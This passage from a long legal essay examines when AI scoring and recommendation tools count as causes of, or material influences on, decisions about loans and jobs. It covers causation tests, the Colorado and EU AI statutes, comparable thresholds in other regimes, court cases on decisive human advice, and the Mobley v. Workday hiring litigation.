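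A bank's log could serve as a similar record, but Audita's advantage depends on rerunning the incident, and nobody can rerun a loan officer's decision without the mark. On 184 logs that Du and Chen could not replay, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models. Audita also cannot detect anything outside the record, such as a manager telling the officer in the corridor to stop overruling the software.

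## Substantial factor and the thresholds in AI laws

Under the NESS test, a change of address worth one risk point out of 150 can be a cause of a refused loan. The substantial factor test lets a court ignore contributions that small. A substantial factor contributed enough to a result to count in law, even if the result might have happened without it. Legislators have since used this phrase, and others like it, to decide which AI tools need safeguards, so the test is now relevant to the oversight question as well as to lawsuits.

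### The test in the Restatements

The best-known version of the substantial factor test is in the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965). The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, writes the Restatements to summarise American common law. They are not binding, but courts often adopt them. Section 431 makes careless conduct a legal cause of harm if it was "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm" and no other rule excuses the defendant.

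Section 432 adds a but-for requirement, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the harm would have happened anyway. The exception is for two forces that are both "actively operating" and would each have been enough alone to cause the harm, such as two fires that merge before they reach a house. A jury may then find that the defendant's fire was a substantial factor.

The considerations to weigh under Section 433 include how many other factors contributed and how strongly, how much time passed before the harm, and whether the defendant set off forces that kept operating until it occurred or only created a situation that was harmless until someone else acted.

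The test fits advisory outputs less well than one might expect. At lender A, the officer signed 190 refusals without opening a file, and in 180 of them the file would have led to a refusal anyway. The unread files had no effect on the officer's decisions, so the exception for two active forces does not seem to apply. Read literally, section 432 means that the mark was not a substantial factor in those 180 refusals, just as it was not a but-for cause. Judges would probably avoid this result, as they do in other cases of pre-emption. A score is also harmless until an officer acts on it, which weighs against treating it as a substantial factor under section 433.

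The American Law Institute dropped the substantial factor test from the Third Restatement, in a volume published in 2010. Its main complaint was that courts used the test in opposite ways. Some applied it as an easier standard for claimants who could not prove but-for causation, while others made it an additional requirement for claimants who could. The Third Restatement replaces the test with separate rules. Section 26 adopts the but-for test. Section 27 covers several causes that would each have been enough to produce the harm, and its commentary extends the rule to sets of causes in much the same way as the NESS test. Section 36 excuses a defendant who made only a trivial contribution to such a set.

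Massachusetts's highest court followed in *Doull v. Foster* (2021), telling trial judges to use the but-for test in most negligence cases. California still uses the "substantial factor" test.

### A label or a method

California's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one "that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm". It must be more than remote or trivial. Critics say this states a conclusion but gives no method for reaching it. Jurors who already think a score contributed enough will call it substantial, and the instruction gives other jurors no reason to change their minds. The US Supreme Court rejected a contributing-cause test in *Burrage* partly on similar grounds.

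The substantial factor test lets a court weigh contributions, which neither the but-for test nor the NESS test does. If 60 of an applicant's 150 risk points came from a vendor's score and one came from a change of address, a court can call the first substantial and the second trivial without knowing exactly where the line is. The test's vagueness does little harm if most cases are as clear as this one.

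But weighing the factors works only if the decision-maker adds them up. If any two of three negatives lead to a refusal, the low score, the unstable income and the missing documents are interchangeable, and any percentage assigned to the score would be invented. An officer who forms an impression from a file has no weights to report either. Weighing seems more useful later, when a court already knows that the vendor and the lender both contributed and has to divide liability between them. Colorado's new law uses it this way for discrimination claims.

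### Colorado's first definition

Colorado passed what was widely described as the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). It regulated AI systems that made a "consequential decision", such as one about a job or a loan, or were a substantial factor in making one. The Act defined a substantial factor as a factor that:

- "assists in making a consequential decision";
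- "is capable of altering the outcome" of that decision;
- comes from an AI system.

It added that the term covers any AI prediction or recommendation about a consumer that someone uses as a basis for such a decision. Despite the word "substantial", the definition sets no minimum size. A factor worth one point in 150 would qualify if that point could ever change a decision. This standard is far looser than anything in the Second Restatement.

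The Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), but in 2025 they could agree only to postpone it to June 2026. The AI Policy Working Group, made up of legislators, officials and other interested parties, then wrote a replacement. Its March draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), already contained the two-part test that became law in May.

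### Colorado's second definition

The new Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers "automated decision-making technology", which means any technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The duties apply if the technology is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. This requires both that:

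- someone uses the output in making the decision, as "a non-de minimis factor";
- the output "affects the outcome", for instance by scoring or recommending, by narrowing the options, or by changing in some other meaningful way how someone decides.

In law, *de minimis* means too small to matter. The definition leaves out "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses", and the Act separately excludes tools used solely to summarise, translate or route information for human review.

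A lender whose software meets the test must tell applicants about the software beforehand, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within thirty days of refusing an applicant, the lender must describe the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can then have factual errors corrected, though not the score itself, and can ask for meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

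The same phrase also limits liability. If someone sues over unlawful discrimination, the court divides responsibility between the software's developer and the business that used it according to their "relative fault". The developer is liable only to the extent that its technology materially influenced the decision and the business used it as intended. Neither firm can use a contract to shift liability for its own conduct onto the other. Colorado therefore uses the same threshold for oversight and for part of the responsibility question. Because the division depends on fault, a developer that tested its tool carefully could owe little even if the tool's score determined the decision.

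### Whether the bar rose or fell

Two law firms read the change in opposite ways. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new Act may have lowered the threshold, because "substantial factor" probably required more than "non-de minimis". ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) finds the new standard somewhat narrower, because an output must now affect the outcome, not merely be capable of altering it.

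The two texts support ZwillGen on the degree of influence. The 2024 Act defined "substantial factor" without setting a minimum, so the ordinary meaning of "substantial", which would support Goodwin's reading, does not apply. The 2026 Act adds a low minimum. On a natural reading, every AI output that meets the 2026 test would also have met the 2024 test, because an output that affected an outcome must have been capable of altering it, and an output used in making a decision presumably assisted in making it.

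Lender A shows that the reverse is not true. Its officer signs whatever the software recommends, so the mark was capable of altering all 190 refusals, since the opposite mark would have made each one an approval. But if "affects the outcome" means that the applicant would have got the loan without the mark, the mark affected only ten. The old wording resembles a but-for test that compares the actual output with the opposite output, while the new wording resembles one that compares it with no output.

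It is less clear that the new wording requires this reading. The Act gives "scoring" and "recommending" as ways of affecting an outcome, so the attorney general could argue that the software affected all 190 refusals simply by recommending them. The two laws would then differ little. The duty to give notice also favours the broader reading, because a lender has to notify applicants before it uses the software, when nobody can know whose result the software will change. The phrase "capable of altering" was better suited to a duty that applies in advance.

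Goodwin is right that the law became broader in other ways. It now covers simpler software as well as AI, and the legislature removed exemptions for federally regulated businesses such as banks. A bank that could have stayed outside the 2024 Act may well have duties under the new one, though these are lighter because the law no longer requires risk-management programmes or impact assessments.

### "Substantial factor" returns in the draft rules

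The Act allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" through rules, presumptions and examples. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued by the attorney general's office in August, offered two possible standards.

Under Standard 1, an output is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". An output can exceed this threshold even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", which may be the case if independent factors played "a significantly larger role". Standard 2 thus brings back the phrase "substantial factor", which the legislature had just removed, but without its 2024 definition. Ogletree Deakins (2026), an employment law firm, describes Standard 1 as the lower threshold, and the law blog Byte Back (2026) also says that Standard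 2 would make it easier to fall outside the Act.

Both standards include a presumption. The department would presume that a score or recommendation materially influenced a decision if it was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, and it was consistent with the outcome. The last condition makes this presumption narrower than the German Federal Court's, and it would not help applicants who had no mark but whom the officer refused for unstable income.

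The standards differ most in how a business can rebut the presumption. Standard 1 accepts evidence that the officer recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. If lender A's officer had done this, the record would have shown 180 refusals that the mark did not change and ten that it did. At lender B, it would have shown 60 that the mark did not change and 130 that it did. Such a record is very good evidence of but-for causation, and the lender would create it before anyone had a reason to distort it.

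Standard 2 accepts evidence that the officer reviewed substantial other information, that the outcome was consistent with it, and that the officer had the authority and understanding to decide. Suppose lender B's officer reads every file but defers to the mark in doubtful cases. The lender could offer all of this evidence for all 190 refusals, because a refusal is consistent with a doubtful file. It would have a fair argument that the mark was de minimis even for the 130 people who would have got a loan without it. The argument might fail, because the standard also requires the department to consider how large a role the output played. But a definition is strange if it allows a factor to reverse a decision and still be too small to matter.

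Business groups preferred Standard 2. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked for a strengthened version and wanted the department to recognise that software does not materially influence a decision when it only selects cases for human review. The UK Home Office made a similar argument about its visa tool. The argument is no more convincing here if reviewers treat the selected cases with extra suspicion.

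Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the department adopted Standard 2 in a revised draft on 6 October. Crenshaw supports that choice but wants the department to drop consistency between the tool's output and the outcome as a trigger for the presumption. That trigger would apply even when a trained reviewer independently agreed with an accurate tool, so Crenshaw argues that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation".

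That is true of the presumption alone, but the presumption exists to decide who must produce evidence, and only the business has the records. A reviewer who worked independently should be able to show it. Crenshaw also asks the department to exempt tools that apply fixed cut-offs, because they exercise no discretion. But the Act's definition of the technology does not mention discretion, and an applicant just below a cut-off has even less chance of persuading anybody.

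The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other consumer groups complained that the draft rules would let businesses keep avoiding responsibility. The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, but rules on material influence are optional.

Neither standard settles how to treat outside scorers. The department concedes that the Act does not explicitly address businesses that rely on vendor-operated technology, and has asked whether the rules should. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU answered the equivalent question by treating the agency's score as a decision.

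### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act uses a similar phrase, but to exempt systems from duties. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision ...". Recital 53 describes such a system as one that has no impact on the substance of the decision.

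A vendor cannot simply argue that its tool has little influence. The system must also be intended for at least one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned payslips into a table;
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as polishing the wording of a refusal letter;
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
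- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating the applicant's documents.

These conditions concern the system's purpose, so a regulator can check them against the vendor's documentation without knowing how carefully anyone reads a file.

Article 6(3) then makes an exception to the exemption. A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and in *SCHUFA* everyone accepted that credit scoring met it. The lender's software evaluates people's likely behaviour from their personal data, so it is high-risk even if the officer ignores every mark. The same is true of nearly any system that scores or ranks individuals in the areas Annex III covers, so the "materially influencing" test rarely decides whether the systems that raise the hardest questions about influence are high-risk. The exception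 may even undercut the exemption for detecting patterns. Recital 53 gives the example of checking whether a teacher has departed from an earlier grading pattern, which could itself be profiling of the teacher.

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026, but its draft was still in consultation until 23 June. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under the draft, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot actually overturn the output. Bauer points out that this test depends on what the person can do, while a regulator can observe only procedures, such as whether someone was assigned and trained.

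The high-risk duties have not started. For the uses in Annex III, they were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. (The proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR are in a separate part of the package and are not yet law.)

### Seven thresholds

The table below goes from the strictest threshold, which the fewest tools meet, to the loosest.

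| Rule | Exact words | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | A prohibition with three exceptions, and rights to human intervention and to contest the decision |
| California's privacy regulations | "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | Notice before use, access to information, and an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |
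| US federal guidance, OMB M-25-21 | "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" | Testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a route of appeal |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | A yearly independent bias audit, a published summary and notice to candidates |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | "a non-de minimis factor" that "affects the outcome" | Notice, an explanation after a refusal, correction of data and human review |
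| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" | Release from the high-risk duties for systems that stay below the threshold and do not profile people |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" | An impact assessment before launch, then safeguards that increase with the impact |

The GDPR is at the top of the table because of its wording. Since *SCHUFA*, an outside agency's score can meet the Article 22 threshold if a lender draws strongly on it, so in practice Article 22 belongs some way lower in the table for credit agencies.

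California's "substantially replace" test is stricter than it sounds. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the regulations define it as using the output to make a decision without human involvement, and that they define "human involvement" separately. An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision, but the state's privacy agency removed this. Colorado's threshold is much lower, and the CCIA, a technology industry association, complained about the gap in July (*Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking*, 2026). The California regulations also take effect for this technology on 1 January 2027, so companies that operate in both states must apply both tests.

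Under OMB M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies, an AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, credit or access to government services. This applies whether or not a person oversees the decision. The word "a" in "a principal basis" means a decision may have more than one, but the memorandum does not specify how much weight an output must have in the decision to count as one.

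New York City has the most exact definition. Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, and the city's consumer protection department defined its key phrase in a rule. A tool substantially assists or replaces discretion if the employer:

- relies solely on the tool's output, with no other factors;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
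- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

This replaces the vague word "substantially" with a checkable comparison, at least if the employer has written down its weights. But employers can easily avoid it. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 35% is covered. If the vendor splits that score into two scores weighted 20% each, neither outweighs the interview, and the employer seems to fall outside the law even though its hiring decisions are the same. The condition about overruling also has a gap, because a manager who sees the score first may never reach a separate conclusion for it to overrule.

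Employers also judge for themselves whether the law covers them. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. An outsider could not tell whether the others were breaking the law, had no tool to audit, or had decided that the law did not cover their tool.

Canada's directive, by contrast, has a low threshold. It covers even federal government systems that only assist a person, so the degree of influence affects which duties apply rather than whether the directive applies. Officials answer a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and at the two higher levels a person must make the final decision. The low threshold is manageable because systems with little impact have few duties.

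### The lender under each threshold

Three of these rules would not apply to a private lender, because OMB M-25-21 and the Canadian directive bind government bodies and Local Law 144 concerns employment. Suppose they all applied, and the lender runs its own software. The officer who refuses 190 of the 200 marked applicants may read every file and usually agree with the mark, or may sign the refusals without reading the files.

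| Threshold | Officer reads every file | Officer only signs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: solely automated | Not met | Met |
| California: substantially replace | Not met | Met |
| OMB: principal basis | Depends on the mark's weight | Met |
| New York City: outweighs or overrules | Met only if the mark outweighs every other factor or overrules the officer | Met |
| Colorado | Probably met under Standard 1, perhaps not under Standard 2 | Probably met |
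| AI Act | High-risk, because the software profiles people | High-risk |
| Canada: assists or replaces | Met | Met |

The entry for Colorado on the right is only "probably" because 180 of the refusals at lender A would have happened anyway. If "affects the outcome" means changing the result, most refusals could fall outside the Act even when the officer never opens a file. A court should probably reject that reading, because it would be perverse to protect these applicants less just because the software's output happened to match what their unread files supported.

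Otherwise, the thresholds all give the same result for an officer who only signs, but they give different results for one who reads. But the lender will describe its officer as a careful reader in either case, so under the first five rules someone has to find out how the officer works. A regulator can't do that before the lender starts using the software. The AI Act and the Canadian directive avoid this problem by basing their thresholds on the tool's purpose. As a result, a lender with a careful officer has to meet the same requirements as a lender with a careless one, and under the AI Act those requirements are expensive.

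## Human advisers whose advice decides

Judges faced cases about advice that settles a decision long before software gave any. A supervisor's report can end someone's job even though another person signs the dismissal, and one government agency's opinion can leave another with little real choice. The resulting doctrines disagree about what makes advice decisive, partly because some of the people suing wanted compensation while others only wanted a court to examine the advice.

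### A biased report behind someone else's signature

Vincent Staub worked as a technician at Proctor Hospital in Illinois and served in the army reserve. His supervisor and her boss resented his service. In January 2004 the supervisor gave him a written warning for breaking a rule that he said did not exist, and the warning required him to report to her or her boss whenever he had no patients. In April the supervisor's boss told Linda Buck, the hospital's vice president of human resources, that Staub had disobeyed. Buck, whom nobody accused of bias, read his personnel file and dismissed him. Staub complained that his supervisor had invented the offence in the warning out of hostility to his military service, but Buck never asked her about it.

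In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable in this situation. Federal law forbids employers to let military service be a motivating factor in a dismissal. An employer breaks that law if a supervisor, out of hostility to the service, does something intended to get the employee dismissed, and that act is a proximate (legal) cause of the dismissal. Buck's own judgement was also a proximate cause, but it did not stop the supervisors' acts from being one, because it was foreseeable and relied on what they had told her.

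The hospital argued that an independent investigation should always protect the employer, but the Court disagreed. If the investigation leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report, the report no longer counts as a cause. If the investigator takes the report into account, it can remain a cause unless the investigator finds that the dismissal was "entirely justified" without it. Reading the personnel file was therefore a weak defence, since the file contained the disputed warning. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, would have protected any employer that investigated reasonably. He would have held the employer responsible for a supervisor's bias only if the person with formal authority had in effect delegated the decision to the supervisor, for instance by rubber-stamping a recommendation.

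The Court's account of causation applies well to AI. Suppose an AI marks a loan application "refuse" because of another person's debts, and the loan officer opens the file and finds the same debts listed there. The officer has investigated, but only by consulting a record with the same mistake. Calling the applicant would have been an independent check.

Shifting the burden of proof would also help applicants. Under the statute in *Staub*, once the employee proves that bias was a motivating factor, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. If a similar rule applied to lender A, whose officer signed 190 refusals unread, the lender would have to show which 180 of those applicants it would have refused without the software. Under an ordinary but-for test, each applicant has to prove that the lender would not have refused them without it.

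The rule about intent does not carry over to software, which has no hostility and whose vendor seldom means to harm a particular applicant. A federal appeals court decided a case closer to the AI problem in *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016). Andrea Vasquez complained that a colleague had sent her an obscene photograph. He gave their employer doctored messages that seemed to show she had encouraged him, and the employer refused to look at her phone and fired her. The court let her sue because the employer had been negligent in trusting him. The colleague was malicious, but the employer's own fault was carelessness about evidence, and a lender that never tests its software could be at fault in much the same way.

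### An opinion that is costly to ignore

In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the adviser was a government agency, the US Fish and Wildlife Service. It had told the Bureau of Reclamation that an irrigation project in Oregon and California was likely to jeopardise two endangered species of fish, and recommended keeping certain reservoirs above a minimum water level. The Bureau said it would comply. Ranchers and irrigation districts that stood to lose water sued over the Service's opinion. The government argued that the Bureau, not the Service, would decide how much water they got.

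The US Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead. It accepted that the opinion was advisory in theory, but found that in reality it had a "powerful coercive effect". The Bureau could depart from the opinion, but would have to explain why and would lose legal protection. Anyone who followed the opinion's conditions could legally harm some of the fish, while anyone who ignored them risked fines or prison. The Court held that a harm can be traceable to an adviser even if the adviser did not take "the very last step in the chain of causation".

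The ranchers also had to show that the opinion was a final action. The Court found that it was, because the Service had finished its work and the opinion had legal consequences. The Court contrasted the opinion with the census report in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), which the Secretary of Commerce sent to the President. The President did not have to follow that report, and it had no direct legal effect, so nobody could challenge it separately.

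*Bennett* suggests measuring an output's influence by how hard or risky it is to depart from it. A regulator could assess this before a lender starts using its software, without a count of past refusals. It would ask whether an officer who overrules a mark must write a justification or get a manager's approval, and who takes the blame if the borrower defaults.

*Bennett* is difficult to apply to AI. The pressure on the Bureau came from a statute, while the pressure on a loan officer usually comes from the lender, which can hardly claim that its own policy coerced it. A test based on pressure would also miss an officer who is free to overrule the software but too rushed to do so. As precedent, *Bennett* applies only to federal agencies, so a refused borrower could not use it against a private vendor.

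### Whether the advice binds in law

The EU courts have mostly taken a more formal approach to opinions that prepare a decision, asking whether the opinion binds the final decision-maker.

Oleificio Borelli, an Italian company, applied for EU money to build an olive oil mill. The European Commission could pay only if the Italian authorities supported the project. The region of Liguria gave an unfavourable opinion, and the Commission turned the company down. In *Borelli*, C-97/91 (1992), the EU Court of Justice found that the Commission had no choice but to follow the opinion, so its refusal was lawful. The Court had no power to review the region's opinion itself, but it held that Italian courts had to review the opinion as they would any final measure that could harm someone, even if Italian procedure did not provide for this.

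*Berlusconi and Fininvest*, C-219/17 (2018), had the opposite outcome. Silvio Berlusconi, who had been convicted of tax fraud, held a large stake in the bank Banca Mediolanum through his company Fininvest. The Bank of Italy proposed that the European Central Bank (ECB) oppose the holding, and the ECB did. Berlusconi and Fininvest challenged the Bank of Italy's proposal before an Italian court. The EU Court held that the Italian court could not review the proposal, because the ECB had been free to reject it. Only the EU courts could review the ECB's decision, and they could also examine any defects in the proposal that affected it.

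The Court did not need to know how often the ECB accepts such proposals. In *SCHUFA*, by contrast, the finding that banks refuse applicants with low scores "in almost all cases" was crucial. No law obliges a bank to follow a SCHUFA score, so under the formal test the score would always be preparatory, even at a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off.

The formal test has the advantage that a lawyer can apply it by reading the legislation, without evidence of how decision-makers usually treat the advice. It also did little harm to Berlusconi and Fininvest, since they could attack the proposal's defects by challenging the ECB's decision. A refused borrower generally can't get a court to examine the score by challenging the bank's refusal in the same way. The formal test therefore seems acceptable for AI where a court reviewing the final decision can also examine the tool, as it often can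 in public administration. In consumer lending, the test would bring back the gap in legal protection that worried the Court in *SCHUFA*.

*Borelli* might still matter for some AI tools. If a lender forbids its officers to overrule the software, they have no more choice than the Commission did. The output binds the officer who signs, although the lender can still change its rules.

### A letter without a mental process

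*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised the separate question of whether an act can be a decision if nobody made up their mind. Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum in tax and interest. An officer entered some details into a template system, which produced a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including interest. The officer did not check the letter before it went out. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid, but the tax office then told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed interest.

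Two of the three judges on the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had never concluded that Pintarich need not pay the interest, so there was no decision to waive it.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, since automated systems were already making complex decisions without any human mental process. He also thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law to let an authority disown what looked like its decision by proving that nobody had thought about it. In his view, whether there was a decision depended on the authority's conduct and the circumstances in which it took place.

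The dissent is more convincing as a general rule for automated decisions. Under the majority's approach, the less an official thinks about a case, the easier it is to say that there was no decision. Pintarich lost a favourable outcome because the majority found no decision. A person who receives an automated refusal could be even worse off, because they might have nothing to appeal against. *SCHUFA* avoids this problem by finding the decision earlier in the process.

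The majority considered the facts unusual, and the ruling may not extend to an officer who signs whatever the software recommends. The tax officer did not intend to waive interest, whereas a loan officer who signs 190 unread refusals does intend to refuse 190 people, and so reaches a conclusion of sorts, even if it takes only two seconds. A careless reviewer can therefore pass the test easily. Legislation can also avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision, as Australia's Migration Act does for some decisions.

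### What the official knew about the advice

Under one English legal doctrine, how much the official found out matters more than how much the advice influenced the result. The doctrine comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, which the House of Lords decided in 1976. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools rather than carry out an approved plan for comprehensive ones. It had little time to select pupils, and teachers were threatening not to help. The Secretary of State considered the council unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the approved plan.

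The Secretary of State lost. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

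Huq argues that this duty to inquire should cover AI tools. When an AI output materially influences an official's decision, the official should make reasonable inquiries about whether the tool is suitable and reliable, as well as about the facts of the case. The extent of these inquiries would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the tool. This would fill a gap in UK data protection law. Since February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but it does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, no matter how much the software influences them.

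The duty is weak, though. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute about where to rebury Richard III, the court held that the authority itself decides how far to inquire. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because an authority that relies heavily on a tool may need information about the tool's reliability to make a rational decision.

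Huq's version is easier for a court to adopt because it needs no new standard, but it may be too lenient on authorities. A council that read the vendor's accuracy figures might satisfy the court, even if testing the tool on its own residents would have been much more sensible. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where the important inputs came from or how good they are. That risk at least gives councils a reason to question vendors.

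A related duty led to a stricter result in *Bridges* (2020), where the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty by failing to do enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court thought it understandable that the vendor had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but this did not excuse the police from their own duty.

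A claimant can establish a breach of the *Tameside* duty without showing that the tool changed the result. An official who investigated a tool properly and then followed it in 95% of cases could comply, while one who followed it half the time without knowing anything about it might not. But-for causation still matters for the remedy, because since 2015 courts in England and Wales have normally had to refuse relief if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different. The duty applies only to public bodies, so it would not help anyone refused by a private lender.

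### Suing the vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, and that every employer rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. US employment discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer, so the case partly depends on whether a supplier of screening software can be an agent.

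In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a software vendor such as Workday can be an employer's agent if the employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. It does not matter whether the firm uses people or software. In an earlier case, *Spirt*, a court had held an outside pension administrator liable for using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin pointed out that under Workday's argument the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

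Lin's rule does not cover every supplier. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent, because the spreadsheet only applies a criterion the employer chose. Lin distinguished this from software that participates in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. At this stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so she did not find that Workday's software worked that way.

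Mobley also does not have to prove intent, the requirement that limits *Staub*. Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him argue disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent. One piece of evidence was a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests automation but not necessarily AI. Workday told the court in 2025 that customers can set the software to reject applicants for reasons such as refusing to relocate, and that this feature does not use AI.

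The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let other applicants over forty join the age claim. Workday had argued that it does not recommend anyone. Judge Lin noted that one Workday feature grades an applicant's skills against the job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and that a "low" grade might count as denying the applicant a recommendation. In her view, a tool can participate in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone. How much weight each employer gave the grades did not matter at this stage, because the common question was whether the AI disadvantaged older applicants.

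Under this approach, the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Applicants who want the court to stop the practice need to show only that they faced those terms and will apply again, not that they would have got the job. But Lin accepted that an applicant's qualifications could matter for damages, so Workday may still be able to use a but-for argument against applicants who want money.

### Workday's defence at the end of 2026

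Workday lost several preliminary arguments in 2026. In March, Lin ruled that the federal law on age discrimination protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In June, she allowed claims under California law and rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She relied on *Raines* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own part in hiring. The defendants in *Raines* ran medical examinations for employers, so the precedent came from a case about human advisers. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age ruling, according to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

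More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to bring nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to refuse the class actions and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each customer chooses whether to switch on the AI features and that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined.

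Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, compares this defence with Air Canada's in 2024, when the airline told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Montgomery sees blaming the software, as Air Canada did, and pointing to the people, as Workday does, as ways for a company to deny that the decision was its own. The comparison is a little unfair to Workday, since an employer can ignore a grade, whereas no one but Air Canada could answer for the chatbot. Lin's spreadsheet example also shows that a vendor is sometimes right to say that its customer decided.

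Workday's argument about evidence is harder to dismiss. At this second stage the plaintiffs need more than plausible allegations. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's claim that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and offered no opinion on causation. Workday also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a but-for argument with "no output" as the baseline. It would be persuasive if it compared rejection rates for similar applicants. But most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so a list of such outcomes cannot show whether the feature made them more common for older people. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

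## When human review is a real decision

Workday says that recruiters, not its software, decide whom to reject. A lender could say the same about the loan officer who signs its 190 refusals. Laws on automated decisions usually accept this defence if the person's involvement was meaningful, so the defence often depends on whether the reviewer had what they needed to make a real decision.

At a minimum, a reviewer needs the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. Independence also matters, because a reviewer whose view of a case comes entirely from the software cannot check the software's output.

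### What each law asks of a reviewer

Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, last revised in 2018, human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the power and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. That person should also consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

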